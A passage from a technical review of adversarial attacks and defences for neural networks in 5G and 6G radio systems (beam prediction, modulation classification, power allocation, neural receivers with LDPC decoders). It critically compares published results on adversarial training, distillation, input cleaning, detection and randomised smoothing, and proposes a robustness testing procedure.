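*Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (Catak, Catak and Moldsvor, 2021) tests adversarial training on a neural network that helps choose beams. Several base stations receive a phone's pilot signal through wide beams, and the neural network uses the received signals to predict which narrow beams will work best. The data, including 35,000 training examples, came from simulated radio paths at a street crossing.

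The one-step sign attack raised the mean squared error by a factor of about 40, from 0.00021 to 0.00843. The root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, rose about sixfold, from 0.014 to 0.092. Catak and colleagues then used the model to generate attacked inputs, added them to the clean ones and continued training until the results settled. After this training, the error under the same attack was close to its level before any attack.

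This result is weaker evidence than the one for power allocation, because training and testing used the same one-step attack. A model trained on one-step attacks can appear robust while attacks with more steps still work. Catak and colleagues also did not test the effect of random noise of the same size, or how the defended model performs on clean inputs. They did not convert the errors into wrong beams or lost data rate, so the factor of 40 does not show how much difference a user would notice.

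### Attacks, channels and budgets outside the training

The main weakness of adversarial training is that the engineer has to anticipate the attack. In *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders*, Khan, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training for beam prediction needs training data for every possible attack scenario and often overfits to the attacked examples.

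Owfi and colleagues tested this on modulation classifiers, changing both the attack and the radio channel between training and testing. They paired five attack methods with eleven surrogate designs, trained on 50 of the 55 pairs and tested on the other five. The test signals came from a different public dataset with a harsher simulated channel.

They compared ordinary adversarial training with a form of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt. In each round, a copy of the model takes a few training steps on one attack. The algorithm then adjusts the original so that a copy trained this way will do better on further signals disturbed by the same attack. The table shows the share of signals that each model misclassified under attack. In the last column, the models had also adapted to the new dataset using its unlabelled signals and ten labelled signals per modulation.

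| Training on the first dataset | Error without adaptation | Error after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 79.6% | 56.1% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| Adversarial meta-learning | 53.6% | 39.1% |

Adversarial training kept some of its benefit in the new conditions, but the model still misclassified two signals in three, compared with 85.7 percent for random guessing among seven modulations. After adaptation, the advantage of adversarial training over clean training shrank from 13.6 percentage points to 4.1. Adapting to the new channel helped the clean-trained model more than adversarial training had. The results do not include errors without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from the channel alone.

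The "unseen" attacks also used methods that were present in training, because each method appears in 11 of the 55 pairs and only five pairs were removed. The test therefore measures transfer to new combinations of familiar methods and surrogates. A completely new method might do more harm.

Training against the wrong attack can make a model more fragile. In *Where to Defend?*, Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026) studied semantic communication, in which one neural network converts a sentence into radio symbols and another rebuilds it at the receiver. Their attacker has access to the transmitter's software and can disturb the data between processing stages. The attacks target either the embedding, which is the first numerical form of the sentence, or the output of the encoder that follows it. The table gives approximate scores for the rebuilt sentences, where 1 means the words match the original.

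| Trained against attacks on | Score, embedding attacked | Score, encoder output attacked | Change in score without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.10 | none |
| Embedding | 0.85 | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| Encoder output | 0.27 | 0.64 | −0.26 |

Adversarial training at the embedding protected both stages, and it protected the encoder output better than training there did. Training at the encoder output made the model much more vulnerable to attacks on the embedding than it was with no defence, and lowered its score by 0.26 without an attack. Training at both points kept most of the benefit of embedding training and avoided much of the harm of encoder-output training.

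These scores are for a channel with noise but no fading. With fading, the gain from training at the encoder output fell from 0.54 to 0.16, and the harm from the mismatch fell from 0.44 to 0.07. A defence tested on only one type of channel could therefore look much better or worse than it would in service.

Slim and colleagues also trained the system to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. Three of their four defended models gave the same answer for every sentence, so they were right about half the time. The researchers suspect that a smaller budget would have avoided this. The linear model also gives a constant answer when ε is too large, because that is the only answer the attacker cannot change. The three sentiment models would have been rated perfectly robust if the only measure were how often an attack changed the output.

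Disturbance budgets may often be too large. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes found that attacks on Wi-Fi sensing succeeded far less often when the disturbance had to obey physical constraints, such as the correlations between neighbouring frequencies and between successive measurements. Training against every disturbance of a given size can therefore reduce accuracy on clean inputs to protect against signals that no attacker could produce.

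A hardened model can also help someone attack other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested 36 image-model designs and found that disturbances computed on adversarially trained models transfer better to other models than those computed on standard ones. If radio models behave the same way, publishing a hardened reference model for CSI compression would give attackers a better surrogate for vendors' secret models.

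## Distillation, input cleaning, detection and certificates

Adversarial training requires engineers to predict the attack and retrain the model. Other defences are designed to avoid one or both steps. Distillation retrains the model but needs no attacked examples. Input cleaning can leave the model as it is, and detection is used only to decide whether to trust an input. Randomised smoothing guarantees that no disturbance below a certain size changes the model's output.

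### Distillation and vanishing gradients

Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw scores z into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

A higher temperature T makes the probabilities more even. Engineers train a teacher network at a high T, then train a student network at the same T to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. They set T back to 1 when they deploy the student.

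This makes the gradient very small. If two labels' scores differ by 5, the leading label gets a probability of 99.3 percent at T = 1 but only 56 percent at T = 20. To reach 99.3 percent at T = 20, the network has to learn a difference of 100. When T is set back to 1, that difference gives the other label a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The gradient of the usual loss shrinks with that probability, so a computer may round it to zero, and an attack that uses the gradient then has no direction to follow.

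However, changing T never changes which score is highest, so the harmful inputs still exist. In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated distillation on images by using the raw scores instead of the probabilities. Their attack looks for the smallest disturbance that lifts a wrong label's score above all the others, and it succeeded on every distilled network they tested. An attacker can also avoid the problem by computing the disturbance on an ordinary surrogate.

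Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models*, tested distillation on networks that take a phone's pilot signals and output antenna settings for the gNodeB. They simulated a street crossing and two indoor rooms. The table gives the mean squared error under a repeated version of the sign attack, where ε limits the change to each input value.

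| Scenario | ε | Undefended | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 60 GHz | 0.03 | 0.00316 | 0.00203 |
| Street, 60 GHz | 0.10 | 0.01189 | 0.00557 |
| Conference room, 60 GHz | 0.03 | 0.00228 | 0.00249 |
| Conference room, 60 GHz | 0.10 | 0.00508 | 0.00384 |
| Room, 2.5 GHz | 0.03 | 0.00111 | 0.00258 |
| Room, 2.5 GHz | 0.10 | 0.00679 | 0.00265 |

Distillation reduced the error in all three places at the larger budget but increased it in both rooms at the smaller one. In the 2.5 GHz room, the distilled network's error stayed between 0.00255 and 0.00265 at all four budgets tested. Most of that error was therefore probably present without an attack, which would mean distillation made the network less accurate. In this room, adversarial training gave a lower error than distillation up to ε = 0.08 and a higher error at 0.10.

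Catak, Kuzlu and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Distillation based Adversarial Attacks Mitigation Method for Channel Estimation*, applied the same defence to a network that estimates a 5G channel across 612 subcarriers and 14 symbols. Distillation slightly improved its accuracy without an attack, from an error of 0.0277 to 0.0256. The errors under attack were:

| ε | Undefended, PGD | Distilled, PGD | Undefended, one step | Distilled, one step |
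|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0284 | 0.0282 | 0.0285 | 0.0279 |
| 0.5 | 0.0368 | 0.0292 | 0.0347 | 0.0279 |
| 1.0 | 0.0730 | 0.0292 | 0.0530 | 0.0281 |
| 3.0 | 0.3170 | 0.0292 | 0.2345 | 0.0301 |

These results look too good. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 3.0 made PGD nearly nine times as damaging to the undefended network but no more damaging to the distilled one. At 3.0 the one-step attack did more harm than PGD, which is a common sign of gradient masking. Every value in the sample of data that Catak and colleagues print is smaller than 1, so a change of 3.0 would swamp the signal and should ruin any estimate. One possible explanation is that the attack barely changed the input, because it uses the sign of the gradient, which is zero wherever the gradient is exactly zero. A test with random noise of the same size would have shown whether the network could tolerate such changes.

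Both papers state that distillation lowers gradients to zero. This describes gradient masking, but they count it as protection. Kuzlu and colleagues ran only attacks that follow the gradient of the ordinary loss. Catak and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it raised even the undefended network's error by only about 5 percent, so it could not test the defence. Neither group tried transferring attacks from the undefended network to the distilled one.

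It is also unclear what the temperature did in these experiments. The softmax formula applies to models that choose among labels, but both models output continuous values. Neither paper explains how the temperature applies to such outputs.

### Cleaning the input before the model uses it

A denoising autoencoder learns to rebuild an input without the attacker's disturbance. Engineers train it on pairs of attacked and clean inputs, with the clean version as the target. They also pair clean inputs with themselves, because an input in service may or may not have been attacked. The prediction model then receives the rebuilt input instead of the original.

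In *Defending Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning-Based Power Allocation in Massive MIMO*, Sahay, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used an autoencoder to protect power-allocation networks in the same four-cell setting as Manoj and colleagues. They likewise counted an attack as successful if the allocated power exceeded a cell's limit. PGD attacks with a step size of 0.05 succeeded 99.3 percent of the time against the larger of two networks, and the autoencoder reduced this to 24.0 percent.

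Sahay and colleagues tested far larger attacks than Manoj and colleagues did. They scale user positions before attacking them, and ten steps of 0.05 move a user by up to about 100 metres. Their strongest attack uses steps of 0.10 and moves users by up to about 205 metres in cells 250 metres wide. At full size, it would place most users outside their cell, where a simple plausibility check would catch them. At this strength, with maximum-ratio beamforming, adversarial training and distillation both failed almost completely, while the autoencoder held the attack's success rate to about 10 percent. When the attacker used a surrogate model, distillation was worse than no defence, with attack success rates of 82 and 70 percent respectively.

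The autoencoder's effect on clean inputs depended on the type of beamforming. The table shows how often the predicted total exceeded the limit with no attack.

| Network and beamforming | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, M-MMSE | 5.3% | 14.6% |
| Larger, M-MMSE | 9.2% | 20.6% |
| Smaller, maximum-ratio | 4.6% | 0.7% |
| Larger, maximum-ratio | 6.0% | 2.7% |

The improvement in the last two rows may not mean that the power allocations were better. The published autoencoder compresses 40 coordinates into 16 numbers using only linear layers. If users' positions are independent of one another, such a network can preserve at most 40 percent of their variation. The rebuilt positions would then lie closer to the average than the real ones, which would make extreme totals rarer. A network that gave every group of users the same allocation could also stay within the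 limit every time. Sahay and colleagues do not report users' data rates, which would show whether the power still went to the right users.

In a later study, Khan and colleagues combined input cleaning with a method for choosing which beams to measure. They simulated a gNodeB with 32 antennas in downtown Boston, where a neural network uses the signal strengths of some wide sensing beams to pick the best of 128 narrow beams.

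To choose the sensing beams, they fitted a model in which each quantity is a weighted sum of earlier ones plus independent noise:

z = Bz + e.

Here z holds the 32 sensing-beam strengths and the index of the best narrow beam, B holds the weights, and e is the noise. If the noise is not Gaussian, the order of the variables can be inferred from the data. The method keeps the beams with a direct link to the best-beam index, then adds those with the most links to other beams until it has 13. Khan and colleagues call this causal feature selection, although beam strengths do not cause one another, since they all depend on where the phone is. On 4,000 samples it took 15 seconds, while a standard method for explaining models' decisions took three and a half hours. The two methods had 12 of their 13 chosen beams in common.

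Measuring fewer beams saves time, but does not protect the model. The protection comes from a variational autoencoder, which turns the 13 readings into a mean μ and a variance σ² for each of eight hidden numbers, draws a random value from each distribution, and rebuilds the readings from those values. Training minimises

0.9 ‖x̂ − x‖² + 0.5 · ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1),

where x is the clean input and x̂ the rebuilt one. The second term keeps the hidden numbers close to a standard normal distribution, which discourages the network from storing every detail of an attacked input. Khan and colleagues then trained the autoencoder and the beam predictor together, a step called fine-tuning. Without an attack or defence, the predictor chose the right beam 90.3 percent of the time. The table gives its accuracy when the attacker knows the predictor but not the autoencoder.

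| PSR at the input | No defence | Distillation | Autoencoder | Autoencoder, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 79.5% | 88.4% | 85.2% | 90.2% |
| −10 dB | 45.5% | 69.9% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| 0 dB | 4.7% | 45.3% | 72.4% | 85.4% |

At 0 dB the disturbance is as large as the readings, so 85.4 percent is surprisingly high. The use of a one-step attack may explain it. This attack uses the correct answer to compute the gradient, so the disturbance carries information about that answer, and a defence trained on such disturbances can learn to read the answer from them. Image researchers call this label leaking. Khan and colleagues trained and tested on one-step attacks, so their results do not rule it out. Testing with PGD or random noise would help show whether it occurred.

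Neither cleaning study tested its defence against an attacker who knew about the autoencoder. Sahay and colleagues acknowledge that cleaning failed against such attackers in computer vision, but argue that an outsider will rarely know every processing step in a base station. That argument relies on secrecy, because an attacker who knows the autoencoder D and the prediction model f can treat f(D(x)) as one larger neural network and compute its gradient in the usual way. If the autoencoder is linear with weight matrix W, the attacker only has to multiply the prediction model's gradient by the transpose of W.

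Cleaning adds little delay. It took 0.87 milliseconds for power allocation and 0.65 for beam prediction. The beam predictor took another 2.83 milliseconds, so measuring 13 beams, cleaning the readings and making a prediction takes about 4.5 milliseconds. A sweep of all 128 beams takes about 10 milliseconds. The total time therefore falls by about 55 percent, less than the 90 percent reduction in sweeping time that Khan and colleagues highlight.

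### Detecting an attack, and what to do next

*Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) proposes two ways to detect attacks on modulation classifiers. One method uses the signal's peak-to-average power ratio, its highest power divided by its mean power. Each modulation has a typical range for this ratio, and the ratio stays the same if the radio channel weakens the whole signal equally. The other method uses the entropy of the classifier's output probabilities, which is higher when the classifier is less confident.

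For either measure, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares two groups of signals by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source. The table shows results for the power ratio under a one-step attack. BPSK, QPSK and 16-QAM carry one, two and four bits per symbol.

| Modulation | Clean and attacked, 50 signals each | Both clean, 50 each | Clean and attacked, 200 each | Both clean, 200 each |
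|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 0.00003 | 0.004 | below 0.00001 | 0.99 |
| QPSK | 0.0004 | 0.24 | 0.00006 | 0.85 |
| 16-QAM | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.014 | 0.54 |

With 50 signals and an alarm threshold of 0.01, the test would miss the attack on 16-QAM and raise a false alarm on clean BPSK. With 200 signals, it is more reliable but still narrowly misses the attack on 16-QAM at that threshold. The entropy test separated clean from attacked signals much more clearly, even with 50 signals.

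Both tests are run on groups of signals. Each signal lasts about 100 symbols, so a group of 50 takes about 5,000 symbols to collect. An attacker could do its damage in that time, or disturb only a few signals in each group. *The RFML Ecosystem* (2020) points out that running statistical tests during classification also adds delay and reduces the bandwidth that a sensor can monitor in real time. Adesina and colleagues add that the output-based test works better for some waveforms and channels than for others.

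An attacker who knew about the tests could try to pass them by adding the detector's measure to the attack's objective. Bahramali and colleagues did something similar by training their generator to imitate natural noise, which lowered the detection score almost to the level of guessing. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller tested only the one-step attack, which was not designed to avoid detection.

An image service can refuse a suspicious picture, but even with a perfect detector, a gNodeB still has to choose a beam after rejecting an input. It could ignore the 13 readings and sweep all 128 beams. With the sweep times that Khan and colleagues give, a detector that wrongly rejects 5 percent of clean inputs would raise the average sweeping time from 1.0 to 1.5 milliseconds. An attacker who triggers the detector every time would raise it to 11 milliseconds per decision, longer than with no model, without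 having to fool the predictor.

The effect of rejecting an input depends on the task. For power allocation, the gNodeB could divide power equally among users. Sahay and colleagues describe this as far from optimal, but it would keep the cell running. In a band shared with radar, the safe response is to stay silent, so an attacker who triggers the detector stops all 5G traffic on that channel. A detector is most useful where the fallback works nearly as well as the model, but those are also the tasks where the model offers the least benefit.

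### A guaranteed radius

In randomised smoothing, the receiver makes many copies of the input x and adds different Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. It then runs the classifier f on every copy and outputs the most common label.

Suppose that label A wins with probability at least p_A on a noisy copy, and that every other label has probability at most p_B. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Randomized Smoothing*, give the known result that A remains the winner for every disturbance δ with ‖δ‖ < R, where

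R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from considering the worst possible classifier that fits the two probabilities:

1. Let u be the part of the noise that lies along the direction of δ. Without an attack, u has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The attack moves the mean to ‖δ‖ and changes nothing in the other directions.
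2. The attack makes high values of u more likely. Label A therefore loses the most if f returns A only when u is below some cut-off. For A to have probability p_A without the attack, the cut-off must be σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
3. Under attack, the probability that u is below this cut-off falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).
4. By the same argument, a rival label B gains the most if f returns B only for the highest values of u. Its probability rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).
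5. A still wins if Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ. Rearranging this gives ‖δ‖ < R.

The guarantee does not depend on how the classifier works or how the attacker computed δ, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It ensures only that the answer will not change, so if the classifier is wrong without an attack, it will also be wrong under one.

For example, take a signal of 128 complex samples, or 256 real values, with an average power of 1 per value. Let σ be 0.1, so the added noise is 20 dB weaker than the signal, and suppose p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28 and R = 0.128. The disturbance's total power can be at most R² = 0.0164, compared with 256 for the signal. The guarantee therefore covers disturbances up to a PSR of

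10 log₁₀(0.0164 / 256) = −42 dB.

This is the ratio at the model's input. If a phone transmits 200 milliwatts and its signal and an attacker's weaken equally on the way to the gNodeB, the guarantee covers an attacker transmitting up to 13 microwatts. It would cover a disturbance at −54 dB, which Ma and colleagues used to fool LoRa classifiers, but not the universal perturbation at −10 dB that Sadeghi and Larsson used on modulation classifiers.

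Stronger noise would extend the guarantee, but to reach −20 dB with the same probabilities, the noise would have to be about 2 dB stronger than the signal. Few classifiers could still get 90 percent of the votes right at that level. The noise must be this strong because it has power in all 256 input values, while the radius limits the disturbance's total power, which creates a gap of 10 log₁₀ 256 = 24 dB. The linear formula gives an attacker the same 24 dB advantage over random noise.

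Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to the modulation classifier they had attacked. Adding a little noise (σ = 0.001 or 0.005) to the training data improved accuracy at every attack strength they tested, partly because the classifier had too little training data. Noise with σ = 0.01 improved accuracy against strong attacks but reduced it against weak ones.

They also tested voting with 20 noisy copies. One attacked 64-QAM signal received 14 votes for the right label and 6 for 16-QAM. Twenty fair coin flips would split at least that unevenly 11.5 percent of the time, so the classifier abstained, because it needed 15 votes to reach 95 percent confidence. Another attacked signal received all 20 votes for the right label. Kim and colleagues call that result certified, but their test only establishes which label would win with unlimited copies. Without calculating a radius, it cannot show how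 much stronger the attack could have been.

The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 20 copies get the same prediction, p_A is at least 0.86 with 95 percent confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.1σ. More copies would allow a larger radius but require more computing. Running a 1.25-millisecond model 20 times in sequence takes 25 milliseconds. Parallel hardware can shorten this, but smoothing seems unlikely to fit into a decision that has to be made in tens of microseconds.

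Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by adding a low-pass filter. In the public modulation dataset, clean signals have most of their energy at low frequencies, while one-step and PGD disturbances spread across the spectrum. Training on filtered signals raised accuracy under these attacks by 20 percent on average. If the filter comes after the noise, it counts as part of the classifier and the radius formula still applies. If it comes before the noise, the radius is R/L, where L is the largest factor by which the filter can increase the difference between two inputs.

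On average, the filter removed 1.9 dB of the clean signal and 2.5 dB of the disturbance, improving the signal-to-disturbance ratio by only about half a decibel. For one analogue modulation, it removed 9.8 dB of the signal and only 3.0 dB of the disturbance. An attacker who knew about the filter could also concentrate the disturbance at low frequencies. The smoothing guarantee would still hold, but the extra accuracy might be lost. A 5G signal fills most of its channel, so such a filter would have less empty spectrum to remove.

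### Choosing between them

| Defence | Added delay | Performance without attack | Guarantee | Tested against an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | None | Slightly better for channel estimation; probably worse for beams in one room | None | No |
| Input cleaning | 0.65 to 0.87 ms | Invalid power totals more than doubled with M-MMSE and fell with maximum-ratio | None | No |
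| Detection | Time to collect 50 to 200 signals, plus any fallback | Lower when a false alarm triggers the fallback | None | No |
| Randomised smoothing | One run of the model per noisy copy | Better with little noise, worse with more | Any disturbance below R | Not needed below R |

On this evidence, distillation is the hardest method to justify, because its apparent success has been explained and there is a known way around it. Input cleaning may still be worthwhile against attackers who do not know about it, and it can remove ordinary measurement errors. Smoothing suits classification tasks where there is time to run the model repeatedly and the disturbances are very weak. It does not directly apply to power allocation or channel estimation, because these tasks have no labels to vote on.

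The missing tests would not take much work. Sahay et al. and Catak et al. both published code, so other researchers could attack the autoencoder and power model as a single network, or apply disturbances made for the undefended channel estimator to the distilled one.

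## Neural receivers and the problem of testing robustness

The tests of distillation could not distinguish a robust model from one whose gradient had become useless to the attacker. The same problem can arise in equipment that was not built as a defence. In October 2026, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker reported in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* that standard attacks on two neural receivers did little more harm than random noise. The receivers only appeared robust because the error-correcting decoder behind them masked the gradient that the attacks follow.

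### The receiver and the decoder behind it

The decoder that follows a neural receiver is usually a conventional algorithm that takes in one log-odds value per bit. Its sign shows whether the bit is more likely to be 0 or 1, and its size shows the confidence. *A Neural Receiver for 5G NR Multi-user MIMO* (2023) presents a design in which engineers can change the error-correcting code's rate without retraining the network, but changing the modulation requires retraining.

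5G protects user data with a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code. The transmitter adds bits so that certain small groups of bits, called parity checks, each contain an even number of ones. In Saini and colleagues' simulation, 1,392 message bits became 2,784 coded bits.

The decoder works in rounds, or iterations. In each one, every check estimates each of its bits from the others. If the other two bits in a check have log-odds a and b, the estimate is

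a ⊞ b = 2 tanh⁻¹( tanh(a/2) · tanh(b/2) ).

Inputs of 2 and 3 give 1.69, which is less certain than either input because an error in either bit would reverse the result. Each bit then adds the estimates from all its checks to its original log-odds. When decoding goes well, the estimates agree and the values grow with every iteration.

Saini and colleagues attacked two neural receivers. The Sionna NeuralReceiver, named after NVIDIA's simulation software, has about 4.86 million parameters and estimates the channel itself. Their reduced version of DeepRx has about 0.64 million parameters and takes a rough channel estimate as an extra input.

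### An attack that seemed to fail

The obvious attack maximises the errors that remain after decoding. Let s_j be +1 or −1, whichever sign the log-odds ℓ_j of bit j should have. The end-to-end loss is then

L_E2E = average over the message bits of log(1 + e^(−s_j ℓ_j)).

To get its gradient, the attacker treats the decoder's ten iterations as ten more layers of the network, which engineers call unrolling the decoder.

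The simulated receiver has two antennas, and each records 14 symbols on 128 subcarriers. The attacker can therefore change 2 × 14 × 128 = 3,584 complex values. With the signal's average power set to 1 per value, the limit on the disturbance's length ‖δ‖ is ε, where

ε² = 3,584 × 10^(PSR/10).

At a PSR of −20 dB, ε² is 35.84 and ε is about 6. A disturbance of this size, spread evenly, changes each value by a tenth of the signal's amplitude. The published tests used stronger disturbances, from −12 dB (where ε is about 15) to 0 dB.

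Saini and colleagues compared 100 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a single gradient step and a Gaussian jammer of equal power. All three gave nearly the same block error rate, the share of data blocks that still contain an error after decoding. None had a visible effect up to −8 dB, but nearly every block failed at 0 dB.

The jammer's lack of effect at −8 dB is expected. The signal was about 5 dB stronger than the receiver's own noise, so a jammer at −8 dB has half the power of that noise and raises the total by less than 2 dB. But a computed disturbance of 3,584 complex values should do far more damage than noise, and computing it in 100 steps should do more damage than computing it in one.

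### Where the gradient disappears

Saini and colleagues trace the failure to the tanh function in the decoder, which flattens toward 1 or −1 for large positive or negative inputs. Its slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.00018 at 5. In the 32-bit arithmetic that neural-network software normally uses, tanh(10) rounds to exactly 1, so small changes to an input of that size don't change the output.

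When the loss was taken after each iteration in turn, the length of its gradient on the NeuralReceiver fell from about 10⁻³ after the first iteration to about 10⁻⁷ after the fifth. On DeepRx it reached about 10⁻⁹ after the fourth. The end-to-end gradient was at the same low level.

A small gradient alone would not stop PGD, because PGD divides each gradient by its own length. But if the gradient is near the limit of the computer's numerical precision, its direction may be mostly rounding error, and PGD then takes 100 steps in directions that have little to do with what would harm the receiver.

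The tanh may not be the only cause. In exact arithmetic, the inverse tanh in the formula undoes much of the flattening. When a and b are both 10, for example, the slope of a ⊞ b with respect to each is still about one half. The end-to-end loss is also flat for bits decoded correctly with high confidence. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the log-odds in the correct direction. This is about 10⁻³ at z = 7 and 10⁻⁷ at z = 16, so growing confidence alone could produce a similar fall. Either cause would be gradient masking, and an attack through the whole decoder with a loss that does not flatten would separate the two. Carlini and Wagner's attack on distilled networks relied on a similar change of loss.

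### Two losses that recover the attack

Saini and colleagues then tried two other losses. The first adds up the errors after every iteration:

L_BP = Σ over i = 1 to 10 of [ average over the coded bits of log(1 + e^(−s_j ℓ_j⁽ⁱ⁾)) ],

where ℓ_j⁽ⁱ⁾ is the log-odds of bit j after iteration i. The early terms still have a usable gradient and dominate the sum.

The second loss ignores the decoder and uses the log-odds that the neural receiver passes to it:

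L_LLR = average over the coded bits of max(0, m − s_j ℓ_j).

With the margin m set to 2, a bit counts only if it is wrong, or if it is right with log-odds below 2. The attack therefore concentrates its power on bits that are already close to failing.

At equal power, attacks using the two losses produced block error rates one to four orders of magnitude higher than the end-to-end attack did. When the attacker computed a disturbance specifically for the transmission it was used on, nearly every block failed at every power tested. Because even −12 dB was enough, the test does not show how weak a disturbance could be and still work.

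The table shows that the two attacks produced different block error rates when Saini and colleagues applied the same disturbances to channels they had not been designed for.

| Receiver | Loss | PSR −12 dB | PSR −4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralReceiver | After every iteration (L_BP) | 0.00014 | 0.77 |
| NeuralReceiver | Before the decoder (L_LLR) | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| DeepRx | After every iteration (L_BP) | 0.000014 | 0.54 |
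| DeepRx | Before the decoder (L_LLR) | 0.030 | 0.72 |

The L_LLR attack needed a PSR of −10 dB to make half the blocks fail on the NeuralReceiver, while the L_BP attack needed −5 dB and the jammer −1.5 dB. The largest gap was on DeepRx at −8 dB, where the L_LLR attack caused about 10,000 times as many block errors as the jammer.

The L_LLR attack carries over to new channels because it concentrates on the symbols that contain pilots, whose positions do not change. This concentration of power may itself explain part of the attack's success. If two of the 14 symbols carried pilots and received all the power, a disturbance at −10 dB overall would reach −1.5 dB on those symbols. Random noise sent only on the pilot symbols might therefore do much of the same damage. Saini and colleagues tested random noise only when it was spread over the whole grid, and they did not attack a conventional receiver,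 which also depends on the pilots.

### What the simulated attacker knows

In the strongest version of the attack, the attacker knows the receiver's parameters, the channel, the transmitted bits and the noise sample. The disturbance is also added directly at the receiver's antennas, with perfect synchronisation, so Saini and colleagues claim only a weakness in the receiver model, not a workable attack over the air. A real attacker with one antenna could choose at most 14 × 128 = 1,792 values, and its channel would determine how they arrived at each of the two receiving antennas. The test on new channels removes one of the simulated attacker's advantages but keeps the synchronisation and direct access to the antennas.

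### Why one failed attack proves little

Image researchers had encountered the same problem years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three usual causes of masked gradients: steps with no proper derivative, randomness, and long chains of repeated computation. The LDPC decoder is an example of the third.

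Some results should make a tester suspicious. Saini and colleagues found one example, in which an attack with many steps does no better than an attack with one. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes another, in which a black-box attack succeeds where a white-box attack fails, even though extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker. But *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the five signs researchers commonly check do not cover every case, so a result can be misleading without showing any of them.

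An adaptive attack is a stronger test, but even that can be done badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, and they conclude that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observe that other researchers soon show that most proposed defences don't work.

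For a 5G receiver, this experience suggests the following procedure:

1. **Measure random noise at the same power.** Spread it over the whole signal in one test and confine it to the pilots in another.
2. **Attack with several losses.** Take them before, during and after decoding, and count a block as vulnerable if any of the attacks breaks it.
3. **Redesign the attack for the defence.** If the receiver cleans its input or switches to another algorithm, include that step in the attack.
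4. **Use channels that played no part in designing the disturbance.** An attacker has to commit to a signal before the channel is known.
5. **Take knowledge away one piece at a time.** Start with the noise and the message, then the timing, the attacker's channel and the model's parameters.
6. **Attack a conventional receiver too.** Give it an attack designed for it, because a disturbance made for a neural network may miss its weak points.
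7. **Repeat the test with real radios.** Measure the disturbance's power at the receiver's antenna.

The first two steps take little work and would have revealed the false result here. The last two take more work, and few researchers have attempted them on 5G models.

### How a conventional receiver compares

A high error rate under attack is not enough reason for an operator to avoid neural networks, because conventional links might fail as well. *Unanticipated Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Communication* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on conventional links that use LDPC codes. The attack pushes received symbols towards the point where their bits become uncertain, and puts more power on bits that the code's structure leaves exposed, such as those in many parity checks.

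They compared this link with a learned system that maps images or channel measurements directly to radio symbols. The learned system needed up to 14 to 16 times as much attack power to reach the same distortion. Zhang and colleagues credit its training on noisy channels, which makes the decoder's output change smoothly. If the output can move at most G times as far as the input, the attack's power must be at least

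(√D₁ − √D₀)² / G²,

where D₀ is the distortion without the attack and D₁ the distortion the attacker wants.

A better attack on either system would change the factor of 14 to 16. The learned system also replaces the LDPC code, which the receivers in Saini and colleagues' study keep. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the conventional receiver is safer.

A conventional receiver is also a useful reference when nobody is attacking. *ATLAS* (Belgiovine, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients to search for ordinary conditions in which DeepRx makes more bit errors than a conventional receiver. The search adjusts the phone's speed, the spread of the echoes and the noise level instead of disturbing the signal. For the largest, fully trained model, 100 searches found 51 candidates, and retesting on 1,500 simulated transmissions confirmed 42 of them. The failures were mostly at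 high signal-to-noise ratios, where a tester might expect the fewest problems.

*When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (Elnashar, 2026) reports a more serious failure. With three pilot symbols per slot, an arrangement that 5G allows but the model's training data lacked, DeepRx got every block wrong at every signal-to-noise ratio from 4 dB up. Its log-odds looked normal, so a monitor that checked only their size would have missed the problem. The conventional receiver worked well in the same conditions.

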